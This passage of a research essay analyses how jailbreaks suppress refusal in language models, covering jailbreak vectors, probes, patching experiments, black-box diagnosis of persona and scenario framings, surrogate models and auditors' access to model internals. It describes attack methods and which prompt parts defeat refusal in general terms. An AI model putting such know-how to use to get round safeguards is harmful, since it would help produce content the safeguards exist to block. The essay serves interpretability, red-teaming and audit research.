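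The choice of layer matters for a similar reason. A hidden state in a late layer already contains the results of earlier processing, so a patch there can restore refusal without repairing whatever went wrong earlier. LOCA generally needs fewer patches in later layers, but this may only be because those patches act closer to the step that produces the model's first word.

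## Whether different jailbreaks work in the same way

LOCA explains one jailbreak at a time, so it works even if every attack has its own mechanism. Premise 4 of the diagnostic argument is a stronger claim, because it extends a finding from the attacks a researcher measured to other attacks. A diagnosis based on role-play prompts should also apply to optimised suffixes if all jailbreaks suppress the same signal, but it may not if each method exploits its own features.

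Two papers used large collections of attacks to test whether different jailbreaks work in the same way, and they reached opposite conclusions. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* concludes that dissimilar jailbreaks probably share a mechanism. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025) concludes that different methods exploit distinct features.

### Using one attack's vector against another

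The final version of *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, published in 2026, covers 26 types of jailbreak, 352 harmful requests and seven chat models. For each type that worked on a model, the researchers took the middle-layer hidden state at the end of the jailbreak prompt, subtracted the one for the plain request, and averaged the differences over 282 pairs. They called this average a jailbreak vector.

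They then took up to 20 successful jailbreaks of each type and subtracted one vector at a time from the hidden states at every token. All vectors had the same length, including a random one that served as a control. The table shows how many of the jailbreaks still succeeded:

| Model | Jailbreaks tested | Average over all jailbreak vectors | Least effective jailbreak vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
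| Vicuna 13B | 260 | 2.3% | 13.1% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 260 | 2.4% | 13.9% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 240 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 280 | 4.5% | 10.7% | 71.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 37 | 0% | 0% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37 | 2.5% | 5.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50 | 14.1% | 17.8% | 57.2% |

The Llama results rest on only two or three types of jailbreak, because most of the others rarely worked on those models. The averages also include each vector's effect on its own type, but excluding it only raises the worst average for the first four models from 13.9% to 15%. Results for single pairs of vector and jailbreak type vary more. In MPT, a vector from prompts that ask for an encyclopedia article failed to stop 55% of the previously successful jailbreaks of one other type.

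The effect also works in reverse. With a jailbreak vector added, the first four models gave harmful answers to between 27% and 93% of plain harmful requests, depending on the model and vector. With a random vector, they did so for at most 19%.

These effects are large, and they hold even for vectors from GCG suffixes, which look nothing like a role-play prompt. But subtracting the vectors may work partly because it damages the model. Qwen, where the method worked best, lost 16 percentage points on MMLU, a general knowledge test, while the other models lost at most about 5. MMLU also doesn't test whether the edited model would refuse a harmless request in the same framing.

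### Why the plot showed separate groups

The 2024 version of *Understanding Jailbreak Success* also included a PCA plot of the paired differences. Each type of jailbreak formed its own cluster, even GCG, whose suffixes differ from prompt to prompt. In the Vicuna models, types with a similar style lay close together. For example, the types that restrict the wording of the reply were near each other, as were two types that embed the request among unrelated writing tasks. This grouping was weaker in Qwen and MPT.

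The researchers warned against taking separate clusters for separate mechanisms. In a steering experiment, they found a common component that the plot had not suggested. PCA removes the average shift, so the plot could not have shown a component that all types share equally.

Suppose that three types of jailbreak shift a hidden state along five coordinates, which track harmfulness, prompt length and three styles:

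| Type | Shift caused by the jailbreak | After PCA subtracts the mean |
|---|---|---|
| First | (−2, 3, 3, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 2, −1, −1) |
| Second | (−2, 3, 0, 3, 0) | (0, 0, −1, 2, −1) |
| Third | (−2, 3, 0, 0, 3) | (0, 0, −1, −1, 2) |

The plot shows three clusters at the corners of a triangle. It no longer shows the increase in length or the drop in harmfulness that all three jailbreaks share. If the model refuses whenever harmfulness is above 0, and each jailbreak lowers the plain request's harmfulness from 1 to −1, then subtracting any of the three vectors raises it back to 1 and restores refusal.

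Cosine similarity does not subtract the mean, so it can detect shared components. It is 13/22 (0.59) for every pair in the example. In the four main models, the average similarity between jailbreak vectors was between 0.49 and 0.66. These vectors were less similar to two controls, one for happiness and one for translation into Italian, which rarely worked as a jailbreak. The similarity is therefore unlikely to be a general property of the models' hidden states. But neither control adds the long instructions found in many jailbreaks, so some of the similarity may come from the extra text.

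### How much of the common component is harmfulness

The researchers suspected that the common component was the model representing the request as less harmful. They had ChatGPT rewrite harmful questions as harmless ones with most of the same words, and computed a harmfulness vector as the difference in means between the two sets. They then removed the part of each jailbreak vector that lies along the harmfulness vector.

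The remaining vectors were almost as similar to one another as before, but they restored refusal much less often. On Vicuna 13B, 48% of the jailbreaks still succeeded, up from 2.3% with the full vectors. The share rose from 0.1% to 30% on Qwen and from 0% to 58% on Llama 2. On MPT it barely changed, from 4.5% to 6.6%. (The paper's summary gives identical figures for Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, but its detailed results imply 19% for the former and 35% for the latter.)

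Comparing these figures with those for the random vector gives a rough idea of how much harmfulness matters. Removing harmfulness eliminated about 70% of the jailbreak vectors' advantage over the random vector on both Vicuna models, about half on Qwen, and 3% on MPT. Lower harmfulness may therefore be a large part of the common component in some models, but it can't be all of it.

The result also shows why similar vectors are weak evidence of a shared mechanism. In the example with three types, removing harmfulness from the vectors stops them from restoring refusal at all, but it lowers their cosine similarity only from 0.59 to 0.50 because they still share a length component.

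Successful jailbreaks lowered the measured harmfulness in most models, strongly in Vicuna 13B and much less in MPT. But the size of the drop had no clear relation to how often a type of jailbreak succeeded. Prompts asking for poems caused one of the largest drops but worked only 33% of the time on Vicuna 13B. A persona prompt caused a smaller drop in Qwen and worked 96% of the time. These comparisons are between types, and they measure the drop only in successful prompts. Testing whether a larger drop makes an attack more likely to succeed would require comparing successes and failures of the same type.

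The harmfulness vector may also track refusal. The 2024 version describes its final token as the tag that ends the instruction, which would place that token in the template. Zhao and colleagues found that successful suffix prompts usually kept a high harmfulness score at the last token of the user's text, while many persuasion prompts did not. This suggests that the two kinds of prompt work differently, and measuring one or two tokens later could easily miss the difference.

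### Probes that do not transfer

Kirch and colleagues instead started from which attacks succeeded and which failed. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and gave the resulting prompts to five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They count 10,800 attempts, although 35 times 300 is 10,500. The HarmBench judge labelled each reply, and the researchers trained probes to predict the label from the hidden state at the last prompt token.

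The probes included a linear one and an MLP, which can learn a curved boundary. On new prompts from the attack methods used in training, probes that averaged hidden states over all layers were over 80% accurate for three models and at least 70% accurate for the other two. The researchers then left one method at a time out of training and tested the probes on it. Average accuracy was typically under 70%, and for many methods it was below the 50% expected from guessing. The probes transferred better on Ministral, which had no safety fine-tuning.

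An earlier version of the paper, by Kirch, Field and Casper (2024), studied only Gemma 7B. The linear probe was 93% accurate on jailbreak methods it was trained on, but averaged 64% on methods left out of training. The MLP's accuracy fell from 87% to 59%.

This version also includes a t-SNE plot of paired differences, in which attacks again cluster by method. The researchers took this as a sign that the methods may exploit distinct mechanisms. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* contains a very similar plot but does not draw that conclusion.

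### Recognising the method instead of the mechanism

Some jailbreak methods succeed far more often than others, so a probe can predict success just by recognising the method, without detecting anything that causes success. On Gemma, one method in the earlier version succeeded 83% of the time, while the median was 4%.

The published figures allow an estimate of how well. The test set had 440 prompts and was a fifth of the data, half of which were successes. That implies about 1,100 successes and, with 10,800 attempts in all, 9,700 failures. Nine methods succeeded at least 10% of the time:

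| | All methods | The nine most successful methods | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | about 1,100 | about 830 | 76% |
| Failures | about 9,700 | about 1,870 | 19% |

Suppose a classifier predicts success for every prompt from those nine methods and failure for all others. With equal numbers of successes and failures, it would be right in about 78% of cases:

$$\frac{0.76+(1-0.19)}{2}\approx 0.78$$

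The real probes did better than this, so they probably used other information too. But each left-out method had its own test set, also half successes and half failures, so a classifier that relied on recognising the method would score 50% there. Accuracy may therefore have fallen from 93% to 64% both because the attack was unfamiliar and because the probe could no longer benefit from recognising the method, a cue that doesn't reflect how the jailbreak works. A fairer baseline would be the probe's accuracy within each method it had been trained on.

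A probe that detects a shared signal can still fail this test if the new attack shifts all the probe's scores. Suppose familiar failures score around −1 and familiar successes around 1, with the threshold at 0. If a new method adds 3 to every score, its failures score around 2 and its successes around 4. The probe labels them all as successes and is 50% accurate, although it still ranks every success above every failure. Differences in wording, which misled probes for harmful requests, could cause such a shift. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that there may be universal features their probes did not capture.

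### A direction tested across system prompts

The AUC avoids this problem because it measures ranking and doesn't depend on a threshold. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* used it in a related test. The study kept each attack fixed and changed only the system prompt, for example by giving the model a personality. On Llama 2 7B, for example, one attack's success rate rose from 2% with the default setup to 58% with a prompt describing a conscientious personality. Without an attack, the models answered none of the harmful requests under any of these prompts.

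For the hidden-state analysis, the researchers used one model, Llama 2 13B, and one attack. They combined 50 requests with the default setup and five personality prompts, then trained a linear probe to separate successes from failures using the last input token. They call its weight vector a refusal-related direction, although they learned it from jailbreak outcomes. They also tested it on 15 role prompts that users had shared online, such as instructions to act as a translator:

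| Training prompts | Test prompts | AUC | Correlation between average position and success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | Personality | 0.976 | 0.94 |
| Personality | Shared roles | 0.890 | 0.61 |
| Shared roles | Shared roles | 0.943 | 0.85 |

The direction kept much, but not all, of its predictive power with a new family of system prompts. The researchers suspect that the probe partly learned features of the prompt family, and they do not claim that the direction causes success. The AUC may also be too high, because the same 50 requests appear with every system prompt. Unless the researchers kept all versions of a request together when they split the data, the probe could have learned which requests tend to succeed.

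In this experiment, predictions became less accurate when the surrounding text changed, even though the attack stayed the same. The experiment doesn't test transfer between attacks, but it means that a similar loss with a new attack is not enough to show that the attack has a different mechanism.

### What the non-linear interventions add

Kirch and colleagues also used their probes for steering. For the linear probe, they added a multiple of its weight vector to every hidden state in a middle layer. For the MLP, they repeatedly adjusted each hidden state to reduce a loss $L$, which measures how far the probe's output is from a chosen target:

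$$h'=h-\eta\,\nabla_h L$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of each step. The linear probe pushes every hidden state in the same direction, while the MLP's push depends on where the hidden state is.

On 100 plain harmful requests, the five models complied 21% of the time on average. Steering towards success raised this to 41% with the MLP and 28% with the linear probe. Steering away from success lowered it to 5% with the MLP and 15% with the linear probe. Kirch, Field and Casper had found a much larger gap on Gemma alone, where the MLP raised compliance from 17% to 74% and the linear probe raised it to only 26%. In both versions, the researchers limited the steering strength to preserve the models' MMLU scores.

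They conclude that features linked to jailbreak success are encoded non-linearly. The results are consistent with this, but the MLP method also has more freedom because it fits a separate change to each hidden state over many steps. It might succeed even if steering along a single well-chosen direction would also work. The linear probe's weight vector may be a poor choice for steering, because a direction that classifies well isn't necessarily one the model uses.

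More importantly for premise 4, the test requests contained no jailbreak. The experiment shows that the probes found features that can change whether a model complies, but not that role-play works through some of these features and suffixes through others.

### How both results could be true

Different attacks could disrupt different steps and still have the same effect on a later signal. Suppose that a model refuses if the sum of two signals is above zero. One signal tracks harm in the request, and the other tracks whether the model's rules apply:

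| Prompt | Harm signal | Rules signal | Sum | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 2 | 2 | 4 | refusal |
| Attack A | −3 | 2 | −1 | answer |
| Attack B | 2 | −3 | −1 | answer |
| Attack B minus attack A's vector | 7 | −3 | 4 | refusal |

Attack A's vector is (−5, 0) and attack B's is (0, −5), so their cosine similarity is zero. Subtracting A's vector still defeats attack B because it raises the harm signal far above its value for the plain request, which compensates for the suppressed rules signal. A probe trained only on attack A would use the harm signal and fail on attack B.

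The real jailbreak vectors are not at right angles, so this example exaggerates the difference. But it shows that transfer between vectors is good evidence that refusal can be restored in the same way across attacks, and weaker evidence that the attacks caused the same change.

The results by layer are also consistent with jailbreaks that start differently and converge on a common signal after the early layers. In Qwen, subtracting jailbreak vectors at layer 4 still left 63% to 74% of the jailbreaks successful, close to the 77% for a random vector. Subtracting them at layer 15 left 0.4% to 23% successful. However, steering may simply be less effective in early layers, even if the jailbreaks share a mechanism from the start.

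### An experiment to decide between them

Researchers could separate these possibilities by patching a hidden state with a value from a real prompt instead of subtracting a vector of fixed length. In the example above, patching attack B's harm signal with its value from the plain request would change nothing, because the signal is already at 2, but patching the rules signal would restore refusal.

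The experiment needs both answered and refused versions of the same attack on the same request. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* already has some suitable examples. On Vicuna 13B, a jailbreak type that forbids typical refusal phrases succeeded 84% of the time, while a similar prompt that permits them succeeded 5% of the time. The paper's main steering tests used no vectors from such ineffective versions.

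The researcher would leave out one family of attacks and estimate a shared direction from the others, using the average difference between answered and refused versions of their prompts. The whole family has to be left out because many methods are variants of one another. In successful prompts from that family, the researcher would first patch only the component along the shared direction, using its value from the refused version. In a second run, the researcher would patch everything except that component.

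| Patches that restore refusal in the left-out family | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The shared component, even in early layers | the attacks share a mechanism from the start |
| Everything else in early layers, the shared component in later ones | different mechanisms that converge |
| Only everything else, at every layer | a mechanism specific to that family |

The reverse patch, from an answered prompt into a refused one, would show whether the same component is enough to make the jailbreak succeed. Both patches also need a matching harmless prompt to check that they are selective. The result could differ between models, so it would be good to include MPT, where removing harmfulness from the vectors made almost no difference.

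## What can be diagnosed with and without access to the internals

Patching experiments need the model's weights. People who test a commercial chat service don't have them, but they can still find jailbreaks and learn something about why they work. The access that helps with finding a jailbreak is not always the access that helps with explaining it:

| Access | Finding a jailbreak | Explaining a jailbreak |
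|---|---|---|
| Black-box: outputs only | try prompts and revise them after reading the replies | find which part of the prompt matters, and whether it changes replies to harmless requests |
| Grey-box: outputs and token probabilities | the same, with a measure of how firmly the model refused | the same, plus a few projections of the final hidden state |
| White-box: downloadable weights | also search with gradients | read and patch hidden states in that model, without the filters of a commercial service |
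| A developer's own access | all of the above, on the deployed model | all of the above, on the deployed model, plus filter records and training data |

An attacker can jailbreak a model without the access needed to examine its hidden states. PAIR finds jailbreaks from the target's replies alone, but Lin and colleagues needed the weights of open models to plot the hidden states its prompts produce. GCG needs gradients to build a suffix, but the finished suffix is ordinary text that anyone can send to a closed model, and it may work there even though the sender can't read that model's hidden states.

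A researcher with access to a model's weights might show that a role-play text suppresses a refusal signal, but would probably need the training data to find out why the model learned to respond that way. Ai2, a research institute that publishes its training materials as well as its models, reports that the interpretability company Goodfire used those materials to trace unwanted behaviour back to individual training examples.

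### What token probabilities add

An answering token's lead over a refusing one is a projection of the normalised final hidden state at the template-end position. It also equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, $\ln(p_a/p_r)$. A tester who sees both probabilities therefore knows the hidden state's position along one direction without seeing the hidden state itself. (This assumes that the service returns the model's unadjusted probabilities.)

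The log ratio of the compliance token's probability to the refusal token's can reveal changes that sampled replies hide. Suppose a framing lowers the probability of refusal from 99.9% to 90%. A tester who samples ten replies would still see only refusals about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and could easily conclude that the framing had no effect. If the reply can only begin with one of the two tokens, the log ratio rises sharply, from −6.9 to −2.2.

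This projection gives little information beyond the outcome itself, and many different changes in earlier layers could produce the same value. It also misses harmful answers that follow an opening refusal.

### A worked diagnosis from replies alone

Suppose a tester has 20 harmful requests and a harmless twin for each, on the same topic and with similar wording. The jailbreak framing consists of a persona and a scenario. The tester sends every request plain and framed, samples ten replies to each prompt, and counts refusals. All the counts are invented:

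| | Plain | Framed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 200 of 200 refused | 72 of 200 refused |
| Harmless twins | 8 of 200 refused | 8 of 200 refused |

The framing lowers refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 36% and leaves refusals of harmless requests at 4%. The unchanged 4% is weak evidence about whether the framing can lower refusals of harmless requests, because the rate had almost no room to fall, but it does show that the framing doesn't raise them.

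If all 200 replies were independent, the 95% margin of error for the drop would be about 7 points. They aren't independent, because ten replies to the same request tend to resemble one another. Suppose the replies to the framed harmful requests break down like this:

| Number of requests | Refusals when framed | Drop from the plain version |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 of 10 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 5 of 10 | 0.5 |
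| 4 | 10 of 10 | 0 |

The average drop is still 0.64, but the tester should now calculate the uncertainty from the 20 requests. Their drops have a standard deviation $s$ of 0.365, so the standard error is

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}=\frac{0.365}{\sqrt{20}}\approx 0.082$$

The 95% interval is about 64 ± 17 points, more than twice as wide. Adding requests would narrow it, but sampling more replies to the same 20 requests would barely help, because most of the variation is between requests.

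Repeated sampling still matters for classifying individual prompts. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) had a judge score ten replies to each jailbreak prompt from 0 to 1. For most prompts, all ten scores were the same, but for nearly one in five, they ranged from 0 to 1. A tester who sampled only one reply to such a prompt could record either a complete failure or a complete success.

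The tester can then take the framing apart. The next counts are for the harmful requests only:

| Text added to the request | Refused |
|---|---|
| Neutral text of the same length | 190 of 200 (95%) |
| Persona only | 178 of 200 (89%) |
| Scenario only | 90 of 200 (45%) |
| Persona and scenario | 72 of 200 (36%) |

Length explains little of the effect, because the model still refuses 95% of requests placed in neutral text. Removing the scenario from the full framing raises refusals by 53 points, and removing the persona raises them by 9. If the margin of error is again about 17 points, the persona's effect could easily be chance, but the scenario's could not. The tester has identified the scenario as the part of the prompt that matters, without access to the model's internals.

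### Two models with the same replies

The counts don't show what the scenario does inside the model. It might keep the model from recognising the request as harmful, or the model might recognise the harm and answer anyway. Suppose that refusal becomes more likely as a refusal score rises, and that this score is a harm signal minus any suppression from the scenario:

| Prompt | Harm signal | Suppression | Refusal score |
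|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, either model | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Framed request, model that misses the harm | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Framed request, model that recognises the harm | 3 | 4 | −1 |

If the reply depends only on the refusal score, the two models give the same replies with the same probabilities, so neither token probabilities nor any number of sampled replies to these prompts can distinguish them.

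How a developer should fix the problem depends on whether the model fails to recognise harmful requests inside scenarios or recognises them but does not refuse. To find out which, a tester needs a new prompt to which the two kinds of model would reply differently.

### Asking the model about harm

One option is to ask the model, in a separate conversation, whether the framed request is harmful. Wang and colleagues asked three models directly whether prompts were harmful, and the models were very good at judging this, but the prompts were not jailbreaks.

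Suppose the model in the worked example calls the framed harmful requests harmful in 188 of 200 replies, and their framed harmless twins in 20 of 200. This suggests it can recognise the harm despite the scenario. Without the twins, the 188 would be much weaker evidence, because the model might call anything that looks like a jailbreak harmful.

Even with the twins, the result does not prove that the model recognised the harm when it complied. If the question comes before the quoted request, every hidden state in the request can draw on the question. The model may recognise harm when asked to look for it but miss it when asked to continue a story.

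A tester can reduce this problem by putting the question after the original prompt, as Zhao and colleagues did in their reply-inversion test. The question can't affect the hidden states for the text before it, so the answer depends on information that was also available there in the original run. But the closing template tokens now come after the question, so their hidden states will differ from those that produced the harmful answer. The jailbreak text also remains in the conversation, and any instructions it contains about how to reply may affect the answer to the question.

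A "no" is harder to interpret than a "yes". The model may have missed the harm, or it may have recognised it and still said "no" because of the persona. Zhao and colleagues could tell these cases apart much better than a tester with black-box access, who sees only the answer, because they also steered the hidden states.

### Filters outside the model

A commercial service may refuse a request even if its model would have answered. In the model card for its downloadable gpt-oss models, OpenAI says that its API and products have system-level protections that users of the downloadable models may have to recreate on their own. A tester who gets a refusal from such a service often can't tell whether it came from the model or a separate filter.

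If a filter blocks a share $f$ of prompts and the model refuses a share $m$ of the rest, the tester sees a refusal rate of

$$R=f+(1-f)\,m$$

The 36% in the worked example could mean that the model refused 36% of the framed requests and no filter intervened, that a filter blocked 36% and the model answered the rest, or that a filter blocked 20% and the model refused 20% of the remainder (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36). Likewise, if a filter blocked all the plain requests, the experiment never tested whether the model would refuse them, and the scenario may have worked by getting past the filter.

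This ambiguity may become more common. Angell and colleagues recommend that developers rely more on external classifiers, because developers can audit and upgrade them separately from the model.

It is sometimes better to test the model and its filters together, because a hidden-state study of the model alone could miss a filter that stops the jailbreak in the actual product. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on evidence in AI auditing, argues that an audit needs at least black-box access because it provides concrete evidence about the specific system. It adds that the results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system behaves in practice. That is a strong claim for a service whose replies vary and whose filters can change, but the general point is sound.

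### What a surrogate can show

A researcher who can't see a closed model's internals may study an open model instead. This is more reasonable if jailbreaks that work on one model also tend to work on the other. Angell and colleagues tested when this happens, using 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 prompts, and sampled ten replies to each prompt from every model.

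A judge scored each reply from 0 for a safe or irrelevant answer to 1 for a fully helpful and harmful one. With $J_j$ the score of reply $j$, the researchers defined two measures for each prompt on each model:

$$\text{strength}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}J_j,\qquad \text{success}=\max_j J_j$$

A prompt that gets one reply scored 1 and nine scored 0 has a strength of 0.1 but a success of 1. The researchers counted a prompt as working on the target model if its highest score there was above 0.5. They used the AUC to measure how well a prompt's strength on the source model predicted whether it worked on the target.

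They also measured how similarly the two models represent ordinary text. They ran 10,000 harmless instructions through each model and recorded the hidden state at the template-end position, four fifths of the way through the layers. For each instruction, they listed its neighbours, the 100 other instructions with the closest hidden states. The similarity of two models is the number of instruction-neighbour pairs found in both, divided by the number found in either. If the models agree on 67 of 100 neighbours for every instruction, their similarity is 67/133, or about 0.5. The researchers rarely saw higher values.

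A jailbreak's strength on the source model predicted its success on the target model better when the two models were more similar. No pair of very similar models had poor transfer, although some dissimilar pairs had good transfer. High similarity may therefore be a reasonable guide to choosing a surrogate, but low similarity doesn't show that a jailbreak will fail to transfer. The paper presents these relationships in plots and gives no correlation coefficient.

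The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, and the researchers conclude that it strengthens with scale. That conclusion depends on only six of the 20 models, which form 15 distinct pairs, and three of the six are versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters. The paper counts 380 pairs across all 20 models, but only 190 are distinct, because it counts each pair in both orders and both plotted measures are the same either way.

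Models with similar hidden states are also often related. Two versions of Llama may share training data and safety training methods, which could make their hidden states similar and also make them vulnerable to the same prompts. Some prompts may transfer simply because a mild request in a well-made framing could work on many models, while a severe request in a clumsy framing could fail on all of them. A prompt's strength on one model would then predict its success on another, even if the two models refuse for different reasons.

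### Why the explanation may not transfer

A jailbreak can work on two models for different reasons even if their hidden states are identical. Suppose both models compute a harm signal and a signal that their rules apply:

| Prompt | Harm signal | Rules signal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3 | 3 |
| Jailbreak | −1 | −1 |

The surrogate refuses if the harm signal is above 0, and the target refuses if the rules signal is above 0. Both refuse the plain request and answer the jailbreak. Restoring the harm signal to 3 makes the surrogate refuse again, but the target still answers. A researcher who studied only the surrogate would explain its jailbreak correctly but be wrong about the target.

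Angell and colleagues attribute transfer to flaws in how models represent text, but say the specific mechanism is unknown. They measured similarity on harmless instructions so that refusal mechanisms would not affect it. This is sensible for predicting transfer, but it leaves out the part of the hidden states needed to explain refusal. Two models could group recipes and maths questions in the same way and still represent harm differently.

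Results from open models suggest that diagnosing one model from another's hidden states can be misleading in practice. Successful persuasion jailbreaks usually stayed on the harmful side of Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness score in Qwen2 but not in Llama 2. Using Qwen2 as a surrogate for Llama 2 would therefore misrepresent how persuasion affects it, even though the attack works on both.

A researcher can't directly reuse a refusal direction from the surrogate either. In Llama 3, a hidden state has 4,096 coordinates in the 8-billion-parameter model and 8,192 in the 70-billion-parameter one. To use the smaller model's direction in the larger one, a researcher must first fit a map between them, which requires hidden states from both.

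A surrogate can provide a hypothesis that a tester can check by querying the target. If analysis of the surrogate shows that one sentence suppresses refusal but leaves the harm signal intact, removing that sentence should restore refusal in the target too. The target should also recognise the request as harmful when a tester asks about it after the full prompt. If either prediction fails, that counts against the explanation. If both hold, the explanation becomes more plausible, but other mechanisms could still produce the same replies.

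### From small open models to the largest ones

The models in hidden-state studies are mostly small. Arditi and colleagues included models with up to 72 billion parameters, but the more detailed causal experiments usually use models with 2 to 8 billion.

White-box access to the largest open-weight models is available in principle but expensive to use, because these models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. Angell and colleagues ran all their experiments on one server with eight graphics processors and a total of 1,120 gigabytes of graphics memory. A 70-billion-parameter model fits easily, since its weights need about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A trillion-parameter model would need about 2,000 gigabytes before storing any hidden states. LOCA would also need gradients and a sparse autoencoder trained for the model.

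A model's design may matter as much as its size. Many of the largest open models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the subnetworks in a layer. Angell and colleagues say their results may not extend to these models, among other systems. The hidden states of a mixture of experts can still be plotted for every token and layer, but a jailbreak could also change which subnetworks process the request, and the plots wouldn't show this directly.

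Current models also often reason at length before they answer. This difference is easier to study than the others because, according to OpenAI, its gpt-oss models provide the full text of their reasoning, or chain of thought. Researchers could use such a model to test whether the hidden state at the template-end position still predicts refusal thousands of tokens later.

Outsiders usually can't measure how much closed frontier models differ from open ones. A few accounts of how jailbreaks work inside closed models come from developers, who have access to the internals. Angell and colleagues cite one by Emmanuel Ameisen and others, on the mechanisms behind a specific jailbreak of Anthropic's model Claude. But researchers can't tell from one prompt how common its mechanism is, and outsiders can't repeat the study's interventions without the model's weights.

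### The case for deeper auditor access

Independent auditors with access to hidden states could check such accounts. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than the ability to query a model. For example, an auditor who saw only the identical replies of the two models would have to give both the same diagnosis, although the models need different repairs.

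*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* says that black-box access avoids some of the risks of deeper access, but it leaves open when an audit needs deeper access. Black-box access may be enough to estimate how often a service gives harmful answers. Claiming that a jailbreak suppressed a particular internal signal requires more, because replies alone are rarely enough to identify the signal.

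Developers object to giving outsiders access to model internals partly for security reasons. OpenAI warns that once it releases a model's weights, determined attackers could fine-tune the model to bypass refusals, and the company could not revoke their access. This is a serious objection to publishing weights. It is a weaker objection to letting auditors work on the developer's own computers, because they cannot take the weights with them, though their findings could still help attackers.

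The other objection is secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety information could be useful to malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The company therefore wants evaluators to see more than the public does and to publish their reasoned conclusions. But the same details may be both trade secrets and the main evidence. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, this overlap has already led to disputes and redactions.

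A recent assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows how much this can limit outside checks. METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

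An explanation of a jailbreak could have the same problem. The evidence would consist of layers, features and the effects of patches, and some of it might help attackers as well as competitors. Without that evidence, readers would have to trust the auditor's account of the mechanism.

### Access under the current evaluator programmes

In September 2026, Anthropic and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to give independent evaluators access similar to what employees have. It is unclear whether either company's programme will give evaluators the hidden states needed to diagnose a jailbreak, although one OpenAI partner will study model internals.

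Anthropic announced in October that six METR employees had roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. According to CNA, customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Hidden states are not on that list, but the restriction on architecture could still limit their use, because a complete set of hidden states would reveal the number of layers and the number of coordinates in each vector, which are both part of the architecture.

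OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. Depending on the assessment, they receive model checkpoints (saved versions of a model), source code, training data and other internal material, according to the announcement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Access to a checkpoint does not necessarily include access to its hidden states. METR's agreement, for example, mentions sampling from checkpoints, which requires only their outputs.

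Goodfire's role comes closest to what diagnosing jailbreaks from hidden states requires. Its researchers will analyse model internals at OpenAI, and IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* reports that their access includes internal signals from training. That probably covers activations, but the stated purpose of the work is to monitor training runs and find unwanted behaviour, not to explain jailbreaks of released models. The work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings. Thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

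Critics say the programme falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told reporters that the assessors' access is very narrow and that none of them can read internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

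According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the terms also let OpenAI withhold information from one assessor, Apollo Research, because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property. Any of these reasons could apply to hidden states. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors also include time to fix problems before findings are published (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026). Such a delay is easy to justify for a working jailbreak.

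An auditor might be able to test a specific explanation without receiving any hidden states. The auditor could supply the jailbreak prompts, refused versions of the same attacks and matching harmless prompts, and specify which states to patch. The auditor could give a layer as a share of the model's depth, such as 80%, so the developer would not have to disclose the number of layers. The developer would run the patches, along with random patches of equal size as controls, and return the replies. The auditor could then judge whether the patch restored refusal selectively, but would still need a way to verify that the developer ran the experiment as specified.
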